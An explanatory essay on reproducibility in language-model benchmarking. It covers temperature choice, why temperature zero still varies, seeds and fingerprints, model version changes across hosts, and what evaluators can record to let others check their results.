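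Temperature zero also makes sense if the only goal is to check whether a model has changed on these exact 200 questions. In the first example, one run at temperature 1 has an error of 2.9 points on this fixed set, while a perfectly repeatable run at temperature zero would have none.

Miller's examples are a less reliable guide to longer replies, because choosing the most likely token at every step doesn't always lead to the most common final answer. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this with four open models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically sampled 1,500 replies to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

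Nearly all the questions fell into two groups. The model answered some correctly every time at temperature zero and less often as the temperature rose. It always got the others wrong at zero, did best at some higher temperature, and then got worse again. (The lowest temperature in the experiment was 0.075. The researchers infer the results at zero from the fact that a model with no randomness must always succeed or always fail on a given question.)

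Many questions in the second group were easy enough that a little randomness moved the model away from its wrong answer and let it succeed fairly often. A test at temperature zero gives no credit for these questions. Lowering the temperature can therefore bias a score downward as well as upward, depending on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

Miller's alternative to repeated runs is to read the probability of the correct token, but this is also becoming harder. OpenAI tells developers to stop requesting token probabilities whenever a GPT-6 model reasons, so repeated runs are the only option left for GPT-6 Astra.

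### Temperature zero or the default

The best argument for temperature zero is repeatability. A second team can expect mostly the same replies, although hosted models vary somewhat even at identical settings. Repeatability is especially valuable when later work depends on a single run. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to search 11,429 conversations for signs that users had misunderstood what a chatbot could do. A second model checked the results, and people then read only the conversations that remained.

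In ten trial runs on a small set, the first model found all 12 known examples every time, but its other selections varied. O'Brien and colleagues ran the full search once and warn that another run might select a somewhat different set of conversations. Human readers never saw the conversations that the first model missed, so a more repeatable search would have made the final results easier to check.

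Earlier practice is a weaker reason for choosing a temperature. Tufino and colleagues used 0.7, which made their Gemini results easier to compare with earlier studies but forced them to test GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Keeping an old temperature is a poor way to preserve comparability if it requires turning off reasoning, a much more important setting.

The main argument for using the default temperature is that it resembles real use, because most people who use a chatbot never choose a temperature. The resemblance is imperfect, since an app may use a different system prompt or effort level from the API, but temperature zero is probably further from what users get. Using the default also treats models more alike when some reject a temperature setting. If an evaluator requests temperature zero from ten models and only six apply it, the test mixes two conditions. Omitting the setting at least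 gives every model the temperature its provider chose.

Tufino and colleagues report that Google recommended a temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warned that lower values could reduce performance on complex tasks. They therefore repeated their test at 1.0, again with 30 replies per question. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.0% at 0.7 and 93.2% at 1.0, the opposite of what the warning would suggest.

Most of that difference comes from one question about orbital motion. The main analysis accepts both C and E as answers, but the temperature comparison counts only C. Flash chose C in 80% of replies at 0.7 and 40% at 1.0, so it may have switched between two accepted answers. On the remaining 20 questions, it averaged 96.8% at 0.7 and 95.8% at 1.0. Even that gap depends on one question, about the surface of a liquid on a slope, where accuracy fell from 56.7% to 23.3%. The test therefore gives no sign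 that 0.7 harmed Flash, but a model that scores about 96% has little room to show an effect, and the test does not show how Flash performs at temperature zero.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% at temperature 0.7. Google then withdrew the model, so Tufino and colleagues ran the test at temperature 1.0 on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with medium instead of high reasoning. The score rose to 88.4%, and accuracy on one question went from 13.3% to 100%. Because the model, reasoning level and temperature all changed together, it is unclear which of them caused the improvement.

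On balance, the default is the better choice for estimating what ordinary users get, and on many current models it is the only choice. Temperature zero is still useful for checking whether a model's behavior on a fixed set of questions has changed, if the model applies the setting. Google suggests that developers who want more predictable replies write explicit rules into the system instruction instead. This is a poor substitute in an evaluation because it changes the prompt, and therefore the test.

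Relying on defaults makes a study harder to reproduce, as Akimitsu acknowledges. The models ran as OpenRouter's hosts delivered them, so each host's software and any compression of the model affected the scores. Akimitsu therefore treats the accuracy levels as specific to the period of the experiment, but expects the effect of the irrelevant passage to last. That expectation is reasonable for settings that stayed the same across both versions of a problem, but the five repeats can't show whether the effect would persist after the models change. Anyone repeating the work will at least know that Akimitsu sent no reasoning setting, which hosts were excluded, and which models ignored the temperature setting.

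## Why the same request can give a different result later

An evaluator can specify every setting, send the same prompt to the same model a month later, and still get a different reply. Whether this matters depends on what counts as the same result. There are three possible standards:

- **Identical text.** Every character of the reply matches.
- **Identical scored answers.** The wording may differ, but the parser extracts the same answer to each question.
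- **Scores that agree within sampling error.** Individual answers may change, but the two scores differ by no more than chance would normally produce with an unchanged model.

For the question about the passing car, the responses "The speed is about 62 km/h. Answer: B" and "That is in the second range. Answer: B" meet the second standard but not the first. In the earlier example, one run on the fixed set of 200 questions has an error of 3.0 points, so the difference between two runs has an error of 3.0 × √2, or 4.2 points. Scores of 60% and 64% therefore meet the third standard, but scores of 60% and 48% do not.

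The table shows what usually happens to each standard when something gets in the way of an exact repeat.

| Obstacle | Identical text | Identical scored answers | Scores within sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling without a seed | Lost | Lost on some questions | Usually kept |
| Rounding differences at temperature zero | Often lost | Lost on some questions | Usually kept |
| Another host for the same open model | Often lost | Lost on some questions | Depends on the host |
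| A new version of the model | Lost | Lost on some questions | May be lost |
| A retired model | Nobody can check | Nobody can check | Nobody can check |

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

Temperature zero removes the random draw, so many people expect it to produce the same reply every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding and to the other people using the server:

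1. **The order of a sum affects its result.** Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.
2. **The order depends on the batch.** A server processes many users' requests together because this is faster. Its software divides the long sums inside the model differently for small and large batches, so the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is.
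3. **A near-tie can go the other way.** The differences are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can put the other one on top.
4. **The rest of the reply follows the new token.** From that point, the two replies can continue differently.

The same request can give a different result later because the reply can depend on the other requests the server receives, which the user doesn't control. If the server received exactly the same set of requests, it would return the same replies. Thinking Machines Lab shows that the common explanation, that the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) may finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating the same multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

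To measure the effect, the lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a person marking the answers would accept either, but an exact-match parser would accept only one.

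The lab then changed the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new software and 42 seconds after some improvements.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version of deterministic inference for SGLang, a widely used program for running open models. Replies still took 34% longer on average than in the ordinary mode. In one test with 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs from the same prompt, while the deterministic mode produced one. At the time, the deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network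 for each token, or models spread over more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. An evaluator who runs an open model can turn it on, but one who calls a commercial API has to accept the provider's software.

### Which tokens are at risk

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that these rounding differences are unlikely to change most tokens. They measured probabilities instead of text, running questions from MMLU 50 times each, in batches with other randomly chosen questions, on four open models and four kinds of processor. At each step they recorded how much the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens changed, and stopped the comparison once any of the replies diverged.

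For about 90% of these probabilities, the highest and lowest values in 50 runs were less than 0.01% apart. For about 1%, the gap reached 5%. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. This follows from how a model converts scores into probabilities. A small change d in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. A score change of 0.1 therefore moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points but a probability of 99% by only about 0.1 points.

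The variation grew with batch size but was similar across models and processors. Fu and colleagues infer that models differ in stability mainly because some more often give several tokens nearly equal probability or write longer replies. A long chain of thought has many more places where a near-tie can change the text than a single-letter answer does. The experiments used one GPU at a time, and spreading a model over several could add more variation.

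The researchers also warn that the effect matters above temperature zero. It does for someone who wants the same text twice, but it matters little for a score. If the probability of answering B varies between 58% and 62% from call to call and averages 60%, the model still answers B in 60% of calls.

### From changed text to changed answers

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured the first two standards separately in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five then-current models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The table shows GPT-4o's results on four of the tasks, with worked examples in the prompt.

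| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Choosing a funny edit of a name | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

On the first two tasks, the text changed on most questions but the answer almost never did. On the other two, many answers changed as well. Answers were less stable when replies were longer, which fits the near-tie explanation. When the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, its results did not vary.

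The largest gap in the paper, about 70 points, is between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy, not between two actual runs. The best possible score is pass@10, which counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right. The worst possible score counts it as right only if all ten did. For GPT-4o on college mathematics, these scores were 88% and 44%. The largest differences between actual runs were about 15 points.

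Even those are less alarming than they look, because the tasks had only 100 to 282 questions. GPT-4o had mixed results on 44 of the 100 mathematics questions. If each of those was close to a coin toss, chance alone would put the best and worst of ten runs about 10 points apart. The third standard can be met even when nearly half the answers change between runs, as long as the evaluator reports an error estimate large enough to reflect that variation.

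On larger tests, scores can stay very steady while individual answers change. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran a corrected version of MMLU ten times at each of three temperatures, all above zero. They called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same letter at least nine times.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Questions answered consistently |
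|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 points | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 points | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 94% |

At temperature 1.0, the smaller Llama was inconsistent on half the questions, yet its score hardly changed from run to run because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The same was true of nearly every model in the study. (The exceptions are two results for Mixtral with standard deviations of about 10 points. Mixtral was consistent on at least 98% of questions, so these are probably misprints or failed runs.)

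The models gave the letter before any explanation, and most runs stopped after three tokens. When a model reasons first, its runs have more points at which to diverge, so the consistency figures may not apply to such models.

### What seeds and fingerprints promise

Above temperature zero, a seed can make the random draws repeatable. Computers draw tokens using numbers that look random but come from a fixed calculation, and the seed is that calculation's starting point. The same seed gives the same numbers and, if the probabilities haven't changed, the same tokens.

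A seed fixes the random numbers the computer draws, but the model's probabilities can still change. Suppose B has a probability of 66.5%, so the computer chooses it whenever the number it draws is below 0.665. If the seed produces 0.664, the model answers B. If a different batch lowers the probability to 66.3%, the same number gives C. A seed therefore can't guarantee identical text unless the server also adds numbers in a fixed order. SGLang's deterministic mode uses both a seed and a fixed order, so it can repeat a reply exactly even above temperature zero.

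OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) offered only "(mostly) consistent outputs" on two models. It also introduced the system fingerprint, a code in each reply that identifies the provider's current setup. If the fingerprint changes between two runs, the evaluator knows that something on the server has changed, but not what. If it stays the same, the batch sizes may still have differed. The evaluator can't use a fingerprint to restore an earlier setup.

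OpenAI has since archived those instructions, and both models have passed their announced shutdown dates. According to users on OpenAI's developer forum, the newer Responses API has no seed setting (*Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*), and the older Chat Completions API still has one, but it is marked as deprecated (*Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*). Microsoft describes the seed on its own service as a preview feature that works on a "best effort" basis and does not guarantee the same result. It adds that a larger output limit generally makes replies less repeatable.

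Losing seeds matters most for the first standard. An evaluator who wants to meet the third doesn't need a seed, and using the same one for every run would be a mistake because the runs would show too little of the model's normal variation.

### When the model behind the name changes

Rounding and sampling change the replies of a fixed model, but providers also replace the models. The model name in an API request may be an alias, such as "gpt-5.5", or a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". The snapshot name refers to one version, but the provider can point the alias to a newer one. A study that reports only the alias may not identify the version it tested.

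Evaluators can't always choose a snapshot. In late 2026, OpenAI's list of model names included dated versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 but none of GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. An outsider therefore can't tell from the name whether GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 has changed since its release.

Providers also shut down snapshots. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 has a shutdown date of 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name, and the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 nano is due to last little more than a year. All four model versions in the 2023 dispute over ChatGPT's code have passed their shutdown dates, so nobody can rerun that comparison through OpenAI's API. New versions come out at even shorter intervals. OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Sol to its API on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (OpenAI, 2026). A newer version can easily come out while a study is still being prepared.

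A model with downloadable weights doesn't disappear in this way, but the company that hosts it can still affect the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that hosts may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities". A host may store the weights less precisely, limit the length of the input, make a mistake in the template that wraps each message, or run software with a bug. The network gives no measurements of how much these differences change scores. Hosts can also set different output limits, as Akimitsu found with DeepSeek R1.

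Scores can also change when a gateway chooses which host handles each request. Suppose one host's version of a model scores 70% and another's scores 64%. If the gateway sends three-quarters of requests to the first host in May and one-quarter in June, with the rest going to the second, the expected score falls from 68.5% to 65.5%, even though neither host has changed anything.

Such differences are hard to detect from text alone. Fu and colleagues cite work on auditing hosts, which compares outputs to check whether a company has substituted a cheaper or less precise model. But two unaltered copies of the same model can also produce different text if their batches differ, so an auditor has to compare answers to many questions. The paired test that Kübler and colleagues developed for compressed models would suit this task.

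### Three OpenAI versions, 50 calls per question

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* examines in detail how individual answers change with a new model version. In July and August 2026, the researchers sent 900 questions 50 times each to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, collecting 135,000 replies. The questions came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following instructions exactly). The researchers requested medium reasoning effort from every model and changed only the model name.

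They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after a correction for testing many questions. To check this rule, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and applied it to each shuffle. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question met the rule.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in score, points | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
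|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
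| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

On all three tests, every upgrade made the model reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the SuperGPQA score rose by 1.4 points, which could easily go undetected in a single run, but results changed on 12% of the questions. Two scores that agree within sampling error are therefore poor evidence that the same model produced them.

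The researchers also drew one of the 50 replies at random for each question and model, as if they had used a single-call protocol. With these single replies, the IFBench score rose 7.7 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, four times the gain measured with all 50. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose 0.3 points with single replies but fell 2.0 points with all 50. On individual questions, across all nine comparisons, answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right 396 times, and only 207 of those changes matched a reliable change in the same direction.

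*What Aggregate Scores Miss* sorts every reply into one of six categories. The table shows the counts for IFBench.

| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,418 | 9,696 | 9,111 |
| Wrong | 4,635 | 4,528 | 4,534 |
| Format failure | 945 | 771 | 1,352 |
| Refusal | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Truncation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| API error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The study's rule excludes only API errors from the denominator. Format failures, refusals and truncated replies count as failures. The researchers retried each request that returned an API error until it succeeded, so the denominator was 15,000 for every model.

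Whether GPT-5.6 Sol does worse than GPT-5.5 on IFBench depends largely on the scoring rule. Sol trails by 3.9 points on the strict check, which requires the exact format, and by 0.04 points on the loose check, which ignores some surface differences. The gap would be about 1.4 points under valid-only accuracy, which excludes format failures and refusals. A company has good reason to worry about the upgrade if its software depends on the exact format, but little reason if its users read the replies themselves.

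The shares of changed questions are probably higher than on an ordinary test, because the researchers chose benchmarks with many questions that the models got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They rejected GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro for having too few such questions. They also tested the models one after another, so a change in OpenAI's service during those two weeks could look like a difference between versions. Mixing requests to all three models throughout the period would have avoided this.

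### What an evaluator can still record and repeat

An evaluator can't stop a provider from changing or withdrawing a model, but good records let other people check most of the work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the full inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates and the settings for generating and scoring replies. For a hosted model, the record should also include:

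- the date and time of each call, because the same name may refer to a different version later;
- the model name in the reply as well as the one in the request, and the system fingerprint if there is one;
- the settings that the request omitted, with the provider's defaults on that date;
- every failed request and retry.

The raw replies are the most valuable part of the record. With them, another researcher can apply a different parser, or count malformed outputs differently, without calling the model again. If a fixed program does the scoring, anyone can also reproduce the original score exactly, even after the model is no longer available. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* publishes all its replies for this reason, along with the request settings, returned model names and times. It cites Baltes and colleagues (2025), whose guidelines for software-engineering studies that use language models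 also call for archiving records of the exchanges.

Publishing the full archive on the open internet can put its questions and answers into the training data of later models. An evaluator with a private benchmark may therefore prefer to give the archive only to researchers who ask for it.

NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each question alongside the averages, and describes the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.

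The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. They use five runs per task. They argue that a model that always fails the same tasks is easier to work with than an equally accurate one that fails different tasks each time, and that evaluators can't distinguish the two from a single run. This is a strong argument for repeating runs in tests of reliability, but the requirement is too strict for all benchmarks, since one run is enough to establish a large difference in average accuracy.

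Repeating a subset of the questions is a cheaper way to check whether a model has changed during a study. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 questions ten times each at the start and again at the end. With the same variation within questions as in the earlier example, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a real change of 5 or 6 points would usually show. At a cent per call, the two rounds cost 20 dollars. The evaluator should also compare the results question by question, since gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

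To catch a badly configured host, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests comparing results on an exploratory set with published scores, but its example set has only two to five questions. A check that small can reveal only a gross failure, such as a host that returns nonsense, because a model with a true accuracy of 80% gets three or fewer of five questions right about a quarter of the time.
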